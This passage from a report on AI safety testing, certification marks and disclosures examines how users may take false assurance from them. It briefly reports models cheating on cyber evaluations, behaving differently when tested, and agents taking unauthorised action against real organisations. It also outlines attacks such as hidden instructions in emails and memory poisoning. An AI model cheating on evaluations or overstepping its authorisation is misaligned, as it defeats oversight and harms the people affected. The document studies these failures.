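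People can also read too much into an average. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the target relies on) more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Both findings can be correct. Suppose an old model breaks one rule in 10 per cent of tests and another in 1 per cent, while its successor breaks them in 2 and 4 per cent. The successor breaks the rules less often overall, but breaks the second one four times as often.

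A test result for one version of a model can go out of date quickly. About a month after the first Mythos report, AISI tested a newer version, also called Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results, in which the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

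Some or all of the rise from three successes to six may have been chance, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. But whether the model improved or the earlier result was bad luck, anyone who took the April result to mean that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower was wrong about the model that had that name in May.

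AISI has found that giving AI agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can solve. A criminal who uses more computing power than the testers did may therefore get more out of the same version of an AI system.

CallSphere, which sells voice and chat agents to businesses, advertises that its service "runs on models from labs with active CAISI agreements" (CallSphere, 2026). Such an agreement lets the government test a lab's models, but it does not show that the government tested the ones CallSphere uses, and CallSphere itself notes that nobody has published how often the tests take place. A test of a model would also miss any fault in what CallSphere built around it.

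The model an institute tests may also have fewer protections than the product people use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its cyber tests give models access to the open internet and turn off some safety filters. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it may overstate the danger of a product with working filters, and it cannot show whether the filters work.

Publicity about large developers can make testing sound universal. After the American institute signed new agreements in May 2026, Doolpa (2026), a small technology site, wrote that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" now took part. It listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta. Yet *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Meta was one of three developers whose systems hacked other organisations during tests.

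Institutes can test some models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them. In the summer of 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found it less capable at cyber-attacks than the leading American models. But many smaller companies sell models they have adapted, and a reader who hears that "the major labs" take part in testing learns nothing about these companies.

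### What a clean result is worth

The last mistake in the table, from "no problem found" to "no problem", would remain even if the tests covered the right version, product and risk. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about:

3 / n

After 1,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such conversations would produce one. But if people have a million conversations with the model every day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a day.

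Even this limit holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its safety tests of the model, OpenAI expanded the section on limitations and wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A reader who knows only that the model passed would miss this caveat.

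### Why benchmarks are not like crash tests

Politicians and journalists sometimes compare AI testing with car crash tests. The obvious difference is legal. An American government agency crashes cars, publishes the results and sets compulsory standards. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that there is also a scientific difference, which new laws would not remove.

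Their example uses Newton's second law:

force = mass × acceleration

No theory connects a chatbot's answer to one question with its answer to the next in the way that engineers' theory of crash injuries connects one car crash with another. In a car crash, a lower speed means the car decelerates less sharply, so the force is smaller. If a car protects its passengers when it hits a wall at 56 km/h, engineers can therefore expect it to protect them at 40 km/h, and at many other speeds nobody has tested.

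Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests. Three are dangerous, such as "Can you help me build a bomb?", and three are safe, such as a request for a chocolate cake recipe. All the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, so a model could get full marks by refusing every request that contains "help". That model might still answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb".

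Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Some tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a". A regulator could detect the toy model's shortcut by adding safe requests that contain "help", but would first have to think of that test, and the model may have learned many other shortcuts.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave. They would require human approval when AI is used for high-risk decisions. For low-risk uses, they would have developers tell users which failures are possible and that nobody can fully prevent them.

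This conclusion is too strong for ordinary use. If testers take a random sample of children's real conversations with a toy, they can estimate how often it answers dangerously in such conversations without knowing why, because the 3 / n calculation does not depend on a theory of how the model works. The estimate becomes unreliable when people start using the toy differently or somebody deliberately looks for a way around its safeguards, and the argument of Stanovsky and colleagues is strongest in those cases.

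The argument also applies much more to passing a test than to failing one, so a safety test is generally better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A dangerous answer from a toy in a test proves that the toy can give one. Similarly, Mythos Preview's completed attacks are good evidence that it can take over a weakly defended network. Testers still have to check how a model succeeded, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

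Many tests consist of single questions, whereas people use AI products for weeks. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes systems that are "safe in static tests but unsafe over time". A user can divide a harmful request into several innocent-looking ones. A product that remembers earlier conversations can store something false or malicious and act on it much later. One that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Tests that put single questions to a model without memory or outside documents will find none of these failures. The paper reviews other people's research and does not estimate how common the failures are.

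ExecutiveGov reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to decide which AI systems to buy or deploy, particularly when they are short of time or money. These buyers may not have time to consider the benchmarks' limits. NIST's draft guidance cautions that benchmarks do not suit every purpose, and some scores measure something other than what their names suggest. Ren and colleagues found that a model can do well on an "alignment" benchmark largely because it is more capable in general.

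### When the results are secret

In May 2026 NIST announced expanded agreements that let the American institute evaluate models before their public release. The following month, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing what it learned about leading models. The institute later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

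The institute had no permanent leader by then, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear officials will tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

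A second American testing scheme is even harder to judge from outside. In June 2026, an executive order by President Trump created a voluntary scheme in which a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the government asks to see before release. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

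Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. Testing can also make products safer even when the results are secret, if developers fix what the testers find. But people who know that testing takes place and don't know the results may treat a model's release as proof that it passed.

The government's testing scheme is voluntary, so it does not block any faulty models. Someone who thinks it blocks most of them will underestimate the risk from the models that are released. Suppose 30 per cent of new models have a serious fault. If developers fix half of those before release, 15 per cent of released models are faulty. If they fix none, 30 per cent are. An outsider cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth when both the test results and the repairs are secret.

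### Do tests give AI companies undeserved legitimacy?

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test is useful only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and that no law forces a developer to withhold a model that an outside tester finds dangerous. They also argue that the testing makes an unregulated industry look supervised.

They also object to where the burden of proof falls. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas an AI developer can carry on unless outside testers show, often in limited time, that its model is dangerous. Even if it is accurate, telling a politician that a particular model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may make them less concerned about the next model.

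Testers may also lack independence from developers. They usually need a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release, so they may hesitate to criticise the developer, and people move between testing organisations and AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from testers they choose. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, because AISI is a government body and has published findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted publicised. But AISI also depends on developers for early access.

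Governments can gain legitimacy from testing too. The UK government wrote in a factsheet that AISI's work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". Testing is reasonable evidence that a government takes the subject seriously, but much weaker evidence that developers are behaving responsibly. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean both.

Defenders of evaluations reply that the tests find real faults. AISI showed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and it found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's overall comparison did not show. A routine cyber test in 2026 accidentally revealed another problem when AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident and investigated why the model involved, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. The incident also shows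 that testing can cause harm.

Evaluation results are useful to governments even if no company has to act on them. Officials can prepare for attacks they know a model can carry out, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre turns such findings into advice for businesses. The UK government also says that developers use AISI's results to strengthen their safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but developers do have a reason to fix weaknesses they have been shown.

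Defenders add that lawmakers cannot require good tests until somebody has developed them. If institutes with trained staff and working methods already exist, a new law only has to make their tests compulsory and attach consequences to the results. This resembles the argument that weak AI laws prepare the way for stronger ones, and it has just as little evidence for or against it.

Evaluators can also publish test results without claiming to certify a model. AISI's report on Mythos Preview stated its limits clearly, and neither of the two news articles about it presented it as approval. This is some evidence that evaluations don't always make AI companies look good, but the results were frightening, which made false reassurance less likely. People would be more likely to take too much reassurance from a report that a model had passed, or from a bare statement that the government tests new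 models before their release.

Both sides could be right, because an evaluation can expose a serious fault to the few people who read it and reassure many others who know only that it took place. Taylor, who set up the American institute and now runs an AI company, argues that safety tests should be public and that people should be able to interpret them. Publishing understandable tests would answer the objection about secrecy, but it would not give anyone the power to act on a bad result.

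Nobody seems to have measured how much undeserved trust these tests create. The closest evidence is the bitcoin experiment, in which the word "regulated" made people slightly less likely to know which protections they lacked. The phrase "tested by the government" might have a similar effect. To find out, researchers could tell half of a group that a government institute had tested a chatbot before its release, tell the other half nothing about testing, and ask everyone whether the government could have stopped the release.

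## What AI certification marks certify and how users respond

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had achieved "ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. An auditor can certify a company against it without deciding whether any of the company's models is safe. The announcement was true, but a reader who took it to mean that an auditor had found Anthropic's chatbot safe would be falsely assured.

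Other AI marks cover a particular product, and some cover whatever their owner chooses:

| Mark | Who decides | What it covers | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certification body | An organisation's system for managing AI | Usually three years, with yearly audits | How a particular model or product behaves |
| CE marking under the EU's AI Act | Usually the maker, and for some systems an outside body | Whether a high-risk system meets the act's requirements | No fixed end if the maker did the assessment, but a substantial change requires a new one | Risks that those requirements do not address |
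| Private seal | Whoever the seal's owner appoints | Whatever the owner's criteria cover | Whatever the owner decides | Everything else |

The blog SimeonOnSecurity compares ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 27001, an older standard for managing information security. The older certificate shows that a company follows and reviews a defined process, but it doesn't guarantee that the company's defences will hold, and hackers still break into certified companies. Similarly, an AI company can have documented procedures and still sell a model that gives erratic answers when someone tries to trick it.

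CE marking is a maker's declaration that a product meets European rules. Under the AI Act, makers of recruitment software will assess their own products, so the mark will not mean that an official has approved them. The Act's requirements for the mark do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a CE mark on a talking toy today concerns other rules, such as those on toy safety. Once the requirements apply to the AI in some toys but not others, shoppers will not be able to tell from the mark whether they cover a particular toy's AI.

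Private seals vary the most. The Swiss Digital Initiative developed one such seal, the Digital Trust Label, for consumers. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI standards, laws, tools and labels, and found that only this label had a recognised consumer mark. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance but "none" as a signal to the market. They also rated the AI Act's high-risk rules "strong" on assurance, which seems generous when so many makers will assess their own systems.

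### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a body with no ties to the AI industry to issue a new kind of certificate that would show how well a system works for the people it affects. Their argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell a carefully made AI product from a careless one with the same advertising, they will discount both companies' claims, and the careful company cannot recover the cost of its safety work. Investors have this problem too. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

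Companies could publish their products' weaknesses themselves, but this can put them at a disadvantage. A company that documents a fault gives regulators, competitors and potential litigants information to use against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this risk. Readers also can't check what a company says about itself. An independent certifier could check the evidence and give buyers a result they can compare across products.

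According to the paper, today's tests would be a poor basis for such a certificate. Most of them examine a model on its own, without its safeguards, the staff who oversee it or the people it affects. A model that ranks CVs accurately in a test could still do harm in an office where nobody reviews its rejections. Advanced models can increasingly detect that they are in a test and behave differently. Most checks also take place before release, although models and their uses change afterwards. Aviation and medicine have established systems for reporting failures in use, but the United States has no general requirement to report such failures for AI.

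Existing measurement tools also mostly measure harm, so an AI tutor could pass every check without helping anyone learn. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would require evidence of benefit for the higher grades of their certificate. The lowest grade would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records.

Relying on existing evidence makes the scheme easier to start but also weakens it. Much of that evidence comes from the pre-release model tests that the paper criticises. An independent certifier can confirm that a company ran those tests properly, but this doesn't make the tests more informative. The first certificates customers see would therefore have many of the limits that the scheme is meant to overcome.

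Buyers could strengthen the scheme by requiring certification. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies look after customers' data, is voluntary, but it spread because large customers began to require it of suppliers. Requiring certification would also reduce adverse selection, the problem with the TRUSTe seal. If every firm in the earlier example had to apply and the certifier still caught only half of the dishonest ones, about 5 per cent of certified firms would be dishonest instead of 18 per cent.

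In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety goals that the state sets.

### Certificates for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings, such as by comparing products online and buying one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents could carry certificates that anyone dealing with them can check. A certificate might list the tools an agent can use, specify how much it may do without human approval, or confirm that it deletes sensitive information after a negotiation.

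Chan and colleagues warn that certificates could give "a false sense of security" if meaningful guarantees are not technically possible. A certifier can check which tools an agent has, but may be unable to put a useful limit on the chance that it will ever break a safety rule. They recommend that certificates include only claims that someone can feasibly verify. This would prevent certifiers from promising too much, but a customer could still read "a person reviews this agent's purchases" as a promise that the agent will never waste money.

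A certificate also has to apply to the specific agent being used. Two people can run the same model with different tools, memories and instructions, and their agents may behave differently. If users can modify their agents, certifying the company that made the model reveals little about any particular agent. Even a correct certificate can go out of date as the agent runs, so certifiers would need a way to withdraw it.

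Website certificates are a useful comparison. When a browser connects securely to a site, it checks a certificate showing who controls the site's address. A swindler can control an address too, so the certificate is no evidence that the site is honest. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could avoid other agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn about insecure sites. An agent told to deal only with certified agents might treat a certificate as sufficient reason to deal with another agent, and its user might never see what the certificate covered.

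For some narrow properties, a mathematical proof can provide a guarantee that testing cannot. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give the example of a robo-adviser, a program that chooses investments for its users. A proof could establish, for every possible client x:

if x is risk-averse, then f(x) is low-risk

Here f(x) is the portfolio the program recommends. Unlike a test, which can try only some clients, a proof covers all of them, including those with unusual answers that no tester thought of. But the proof shows only that the program satisfies this rule. The program could still choose low-risk investments with needlessly high fees, or give the wrong advice to a client who misunderstood the questions about risk.

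### Marks that raised trust

In three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a mark made people trust an AI system more. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. Everyone then rated statements about the system's competence, goodwill and integrity, such as "MyJob is competent", on a scale from 1 to 7.

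In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points. In the second, with 232 people, the same label raised it by 2.06 points, and a version that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. Both experiments recruited young volunteers, mostly living in Germany, through social media and direct messages. Because the same label had such different effects in two similar groups, the exact figures are not very reliable.

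The third experiment had a better sample, 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The label again raised trust in the system's competence, this time by 0.79 points, and raised intention to use it from 3.40 to 4.04. The effect was about the same for a system that recommended music as for one that judged job applications. This is surprising because *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that people wanted labels more when the stakes were high. The label may be working as a general sign of approval, whatever the system is used for.

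### Marks that made no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for mathematical verification the least but wanted that kind of check the most, so demand for a mark is poor evidence that people know what it means.

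Tausch and colleagues then tested certification and verification with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. For three groups, the adviser was a program called FinBot. One group read nothing about checks on FinBot, a second read that the testing organisation TÜV had certified it, and a third read that a mathematical proof had shown that it worked correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

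| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither check raised trust in FinBot. The spread of the answers makes it unlikely that either raised trust by more than about 0.1 points, so the experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one for MyJob.

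The results for investment are less clear. Tausch and colleagues treat the higher median investment as a hint that verification matters, but the three FinBot groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.54, meaning that if the checks had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time). A rough calculation from the overall spread puts the effect of verification on the average investment between a €3,200 decrease and an €11,900 increase. The median is also unreliable here, because many people chose round numbers, so a few different choices could move it by thousands of euros.

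FinBot and MyJob may have produced different results because participants read different explanations of the marks. The MyJob label came with an assurance that the system met the criteria for trustworthy AI. The description of FinBot's certificate said that it covered standards and processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Participants who believed this had little reason to trust FinBot more because of the certificate.

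Two other explanations fit less well. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal may stop helping once people trust a system enough, but FinBot and MyJob both scored slightly above the middle of their scales without a mark. The issuer's reputation does not explain the difference either, since TÜV is well known in Germany and the MyJob label came from an unnamed foundation.

The issuer may still matter in other settings. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels showing a model's performance and energy use. Participants' trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and whether they found its issuer credible. One participant liked a label's simplicity but added, "if what it says is true".

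The word "trustworthy" alone seems to have little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and asked them about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The "trustworthy" group was no more confident about driving with the technology than the "reliable" group, and no more eager to use it. It was more likely to agree that the technology would be easy to learn and that it "cares about our well-being". The agreement about well-being may have come from the group's description, which mentioned caring about ethical norms. Every participant read one of the two labels, so the experiment cannot show how either compares with no label.

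### Why trust and behaviour can differ

People who report the same level of trust may act differently, and a mark could change what they do without changing the trust they report. In the FinBot experiment, trust explained about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. The rest could reflect their attitude to risk, a preference for round numbers or how seriously they took the imaginary inheritance. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence decisions without people noticing, but their experiment did not establish that seals changed how much people invested.

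People can also invest more for reasons other than trust in the program. A client who thinks a certificate will make it easier to sue the bank might invest more while doubting FinBot as much as before. Someone can also trust a certified system but have no use for it. De Almeida and colleagues measured only whether people intended to use a system, so their results do not show whether anyone would have relied on it.

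*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes a study in which 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Before they began, people with a certified system trusted it more than others did (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the system's reliability mattered far more, and the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance.

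The drop in vigilance is the most direct sign in this research that an AI mark could make people careless. It was small and faded with experience, but experience helps only when people can see the system's mistakes. Someone who uses a bacteria detector and learns the right answers will soon notice if it is unreliable, but a job applicant rejected by a certified system may never find out whether the decision was right.

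Experience can also mislead users. After the investment decision, Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that their adviser had gained 10 per cent a year and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent. Participants rated its dependability at an average of 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, although they had read that market conditions contributed to both results. A few good years could therefore reassure investors far more than any certificate, even though they are not much better evidence.

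The FinBot experiment did find one effect of verification. People who read about the proof were more confident that they understood how FinBot worked and what it could do, averaging 3.30 on a five-point scale compared with 2.95 for people who read nothing about checks. Tausch and colleagues did not test whether the more confident group understood FinBot better. If that group's understanding was no better, the mark gave them false assurance about their own knowledge.

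### What happens to systems without a mark

An approval mark on some AI systems should make people warier of those without one. De Almeida and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by asking participants to rate a second AI system, which never had a label. Participants who had first seen a labelled system rated the second one's competence lower on average (3.92) than those who had not (4.21), and were less inclined to use it. Ratings of its goodwill and integrity did not differ significantly.

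This is the opposite of false assurance about unmarked systems. All participants had read that some AI systems were certified and that the second one was not, so the first group's extra caution came from having seen a labelled system. That group may have concluded that labels were common and so taken a missing one as a worse sign. The second system may also have looked worse because it followed one that experts had praised.

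In a shop, a product without a certification mark seldom carries a notice that it lacks one. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, asked 100 people to rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label showing low, medium or high trustworthiness and others with no label. Higher grades raised trust, and people rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a medium grade.

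A middling rating is a reasonable guess about a product that shoppers know nothing about, though Pfeuffer regards it as a bias. It becomes a mistake if makers can choose whether to display their grade, because those with low grades would leave the label off and shoppers should then expect an unlabelled product to be worse than average. Pfeuffer also cites earlier research in which people often assumed, without good grounds, that AI in healthcare and recruitment already had safeguards. People who believe this may give an unmarked product a middling rating because they think somebody has checked it.

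These experiments only partly support the fear that people will trust AI marks too much. A mark can raise trust and lower vigilance, but the null results suggest that it often does neither, especially when the description includes the mark's limits. Even the increases in trust do not establish false assurance. People who read that experts had checked MyJob had a good reason to trust it more, and the researchers did not ask them what they thought the experts had checked.

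The halo effect is largely untested for AI marks. Pfeuffer found that a product's grade did not change what people thought of its brand, which is some evidence that approval of one product does not spread to the rest of a company. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is issued to a company, and customers could mistake it for approval of everything the company sells. The labels on MyJob, FinBot and the smart fridges each applied to one product, so tests of those labels cannot measure how often people make this mistake.

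## Which disclosures correct false assurance

A company that displays an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could add: "This certificate covers how we manage our work on AI. The auditor did not assess our products." That might stop customers from treating the certificate as approval of a chatbot. It would do nothing for someone who has never heard of the certificate and assumes that the law requires chatbots to pass a test. A disclosure can correct only the belief it contradicts, so the wording has to match the mistake:

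| Mistaken belief | Statement that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| A regulator approved this product | No regulator has approved this product |
| The test covered everything that matters | The test covered only this risk, in this version, on this date |
| A product without a warning has passed a check | Nobody has checked this product |
| The seller's authorisation covers this product | The seller's authorisation does not cover this product |

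Most experiments on such statements have been about investments, loans or food supplements. The evidence on AI comes from a few studies of marks and warnings, none of which asked people what a government test had covered.

### Saying that no regulator approved the product

American securities law has contained a statement of this kind since 1933. A company that offers shares or bonds to the public must generally register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give investors a prospectus. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations*, registration does not mean that the SEC has found the company's statements accurate or "given approval to" the security, and it is illegal to tell a buyer that it does.

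The company must also print a notice, known as a legend, on the front cover of the prospectus. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart 229.500 — Registration Statement and Prospectus Provisions* gives two model wordings. Both begin with a statement that neither the SEC nor any state commission has "approved or disapproved of these securities". One adds that they have not "passed upon the adequacy or accuracy of this prospectus", and the other that they have not "determined if this prospectus is truthful or complete". Both end with a warning that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

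Under another provision of the U.S. Code, no "action or failure to act" by the SEC or the Federal Reserve Board counts as approval of a security, so a seller cannot cite the lack of a complaint as a good sign. For certain small offers that are exempt from registration, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of certain statements* also bars sellers from saying that the SEC has determined that the offers are exempt. An investor could easily take that statement as a decision in the seller's favour.

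These rules restrain sellers whether or not investors read the legend. Correcting an investor's mistaken belief is harder, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether the legend does so. Many investors may never see it, because it appears in the prospectus. Individual investors tend not to read the prospectus and rely heavily on advertisements, according to Cox and de Goeij (2020), in *Regulatory Certification, Risk Factor Disclosure, and Investor Behavior*. A similar disclaimer of official evaluation, on food supplements, changed few people's minds even when they saw it.

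Cox and de Goeij's own experiment shows the effect such a legend has to counter. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) approves a prospectus if it is complete, consistent and understandable, without judging whether the investment is any good. With the AFM's help, the researchers designed advertisements for two imaginary bonds paying 7.2 and 7.6 per cent a year. Every version mentioned the regulator, but only some displayed its approval prominently. Among 1,125 Dutch investors, the prominent mention raised willingness to invest by about 10 per cent and lowered perceived risk by about 6 per cent.

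The ten per cent difference was only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, because few people wanted the bonds. Participants also knew that the AFM was involved in the study, which may have attracted people who trusted it. Some of the response may have been sensible, since a swindler might avoid making an offer that a regulator will read. Cox and de Goeij did not ask what people thought the AFM had approved, so the result is evidence that approval makes bonds more appealing, but only suggestive evidence of false assurance.

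Even experienced investors who saw the regulator mentioned prominently seemed to rely on it and were less likely to look for more information. Blunter risk descriptions made the bonds seem riskier but did not reduce willingness to invest, so an advertiser could add a plain risk warning and still benefit from mentioning the regulator.

A statement of non-approval usually has to name the regulator, and the name may suggest an official connection. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *Blackbird’s alarm call or nightingale’s lullaby*, tested this for the FCA with imaginary financial products advertised in tweets. Adding the words "FCA Mandated Risk Warning" to a warning reduced understanding of the risks by 7 per cent but had no detectable effect on how good people thought the products were. Participants may have skipped the official-sounding text or taken the FCA's name as a recommendation.

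In another of their experiments, the warning carried the logo of the Money Advice Service, a public source of financial guidance, with a cartoon from its website. The average product rating rose from 2.98 to 3.22 out of 6, and understanding did not change. The cartoon may have mattered more than the logo. Each of these two experiments had only about 150 participants, but the results are a reason to test official names and logos before putting them in a warning.

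### Saying what a check covered

A scope statement lists what was checked, what was not, which version was checked, the date of the check, and who paid for it. The payer matters because a fee can make a certifier lenient.

Two AI experiments provide a little evidence that such limits affect trust. MyJob's label, with a general assurance, raised trust, while FinBot's certificate, with a stated limit, did not. But the experiments also differed in other ways.

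Where a scope statement appears may matter as much as its content. Mullett and colleagues found that simpler risk warnings modestly improved understanding when they were on a product's web page, but not when they were in the tweet advertising it. In the last two experiments, participants read about a person's needs and had to find the only suitable product. They were 7 to 14 per cent less likely to choose it when the tweets included warnings than when the warnings were only on the web page.

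The likely reason is that warnings put people off clicking, so they read fewer of the pages that would have told them which product was suitable. The warnings may also have made the products look alike. Most of these warnings were about risk rather than who had checked the product, but a caveat about testing could discourage readers in the same way.

Leaving the caveat out of the advertisement is also risky, because people find it hard to revise a first impression. This is one argument for the FCA's policy that every advertisement must be balanced on its own. A company can avoid the problem by not mentioning the test in its advertisement and putting the full scope statement on the product page.

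The statement should also be visible without another click. In *Digital design for financial products and services*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 6,045 people to apply for an imaginary loan. Putting the product information behind a menu or link generally reduced understanding. Simpler information, shown at the right time, helped people understand how much they could borrow. None of the designs materially changed how many people accepted the loan, so a clearer statement can improve knowledge without changing decisions.

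General rules about good design are also unreliable. *Full disclosure* (Smart, 2016) reviewed eight FCA trials of letters, emails and websites. In an earlier trial, bullet points had encouraged people to claim compensation. A firm then used them in letters to customers who had left cash in a machine. The bullet points made no significant difference to claims, but they led more customers to contact the firm, many because they suspected a scam. In letters about mortgages, bullet points cut the response rate from 5.5 to 3.7 per cent.

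A friendlier mortgage letter without the usual repossession warning raised the response rate by about 2 percentage points. These trials show that a format can succeed in one setting and fail in another, but not which format would work best for a scope statement, because they counted replies and claims rather than correct beliefs. Smart recommends testing designs with users first.

### A scope statement for a government AI test

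Suppose that a homework app's maker advertises it as "tested by a government AI institute". The following five lines are an illustration, and the app and all the facts about it are invented:

- Checked: only whether the AI model behind this app can help with cyber-attacks.
- Not checked: anything else, including this app, its answers to children and its accuracy.
- Version: the institute tested version 4.1 in March 2026. The app now uses version 4.3, which the institute has not tested.
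- Who paid: the government. The developer volunteered the model and could have refused.
- Power: the institute does not approve products and could not have stopped this one.

The words "only" and "anything else" are there because readers may assume that everything missing from a list of exclusions was checked. Some readers drew a similar conclusion from the supplement disclaimer. The three examples in the second line should be the things customers most often assume somebody checked, which the maker can learn by asking them.

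A fair statement would also give the result of the check. "The institute found that the model could take over a weakly defended network" is more useful than "checked", but it needs more explanation. If the result is secret, the statement should say so.

Researchers could test the five lines with a randomised comparison. Each participant would see two homework apps, one whose model the institute had tested and one with an entirely untested model. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

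- The first group reads nothing about testing.
- The second reads only that the first app was "tested by a government AI institute".
- The third reads the five lines about the first app.
- The fourth reads the five lines, and also a notice on the second app saying that no government body has tested it or its model.

Everyone would then mark statements about both apps as true, false or "don't know":

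| Statement | Tested app | Untested app |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute tested whether the app's AI model can help hackers | True | False |
| A government institute checked what the app says to children | False | False |
| A government institute tested the version now in use | False | False |
| A government institute could have stopped the app's release | False | False |

The first statement, which is true, tests for overcorrection. If the five lines made more people reject it as well as the false statements, readers would have become generally suspicious without understanding the test any better. The researchers should also report "don't know" separately from wrong answers, because doubt is a smaller problem than false confidence.

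The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40 to 50 per cent. Detecting a rise to 45 per cent would take about 1,500 in each group. The larger sample is safer because the bitcoin experiment found differences of only a few points on some protections.

### Marking the products that nobody checked

With a "not checked" label, shoppers don't have to work out what a missing label means. In the earlier example, a shopper who overestimated the checker's coverage put the risk of a product without a warning at 4 per cent. If the product is labelled "not checked", the shopper should put its risk at 30 per cent, the average for the whole market, however many other products the checker inspected.

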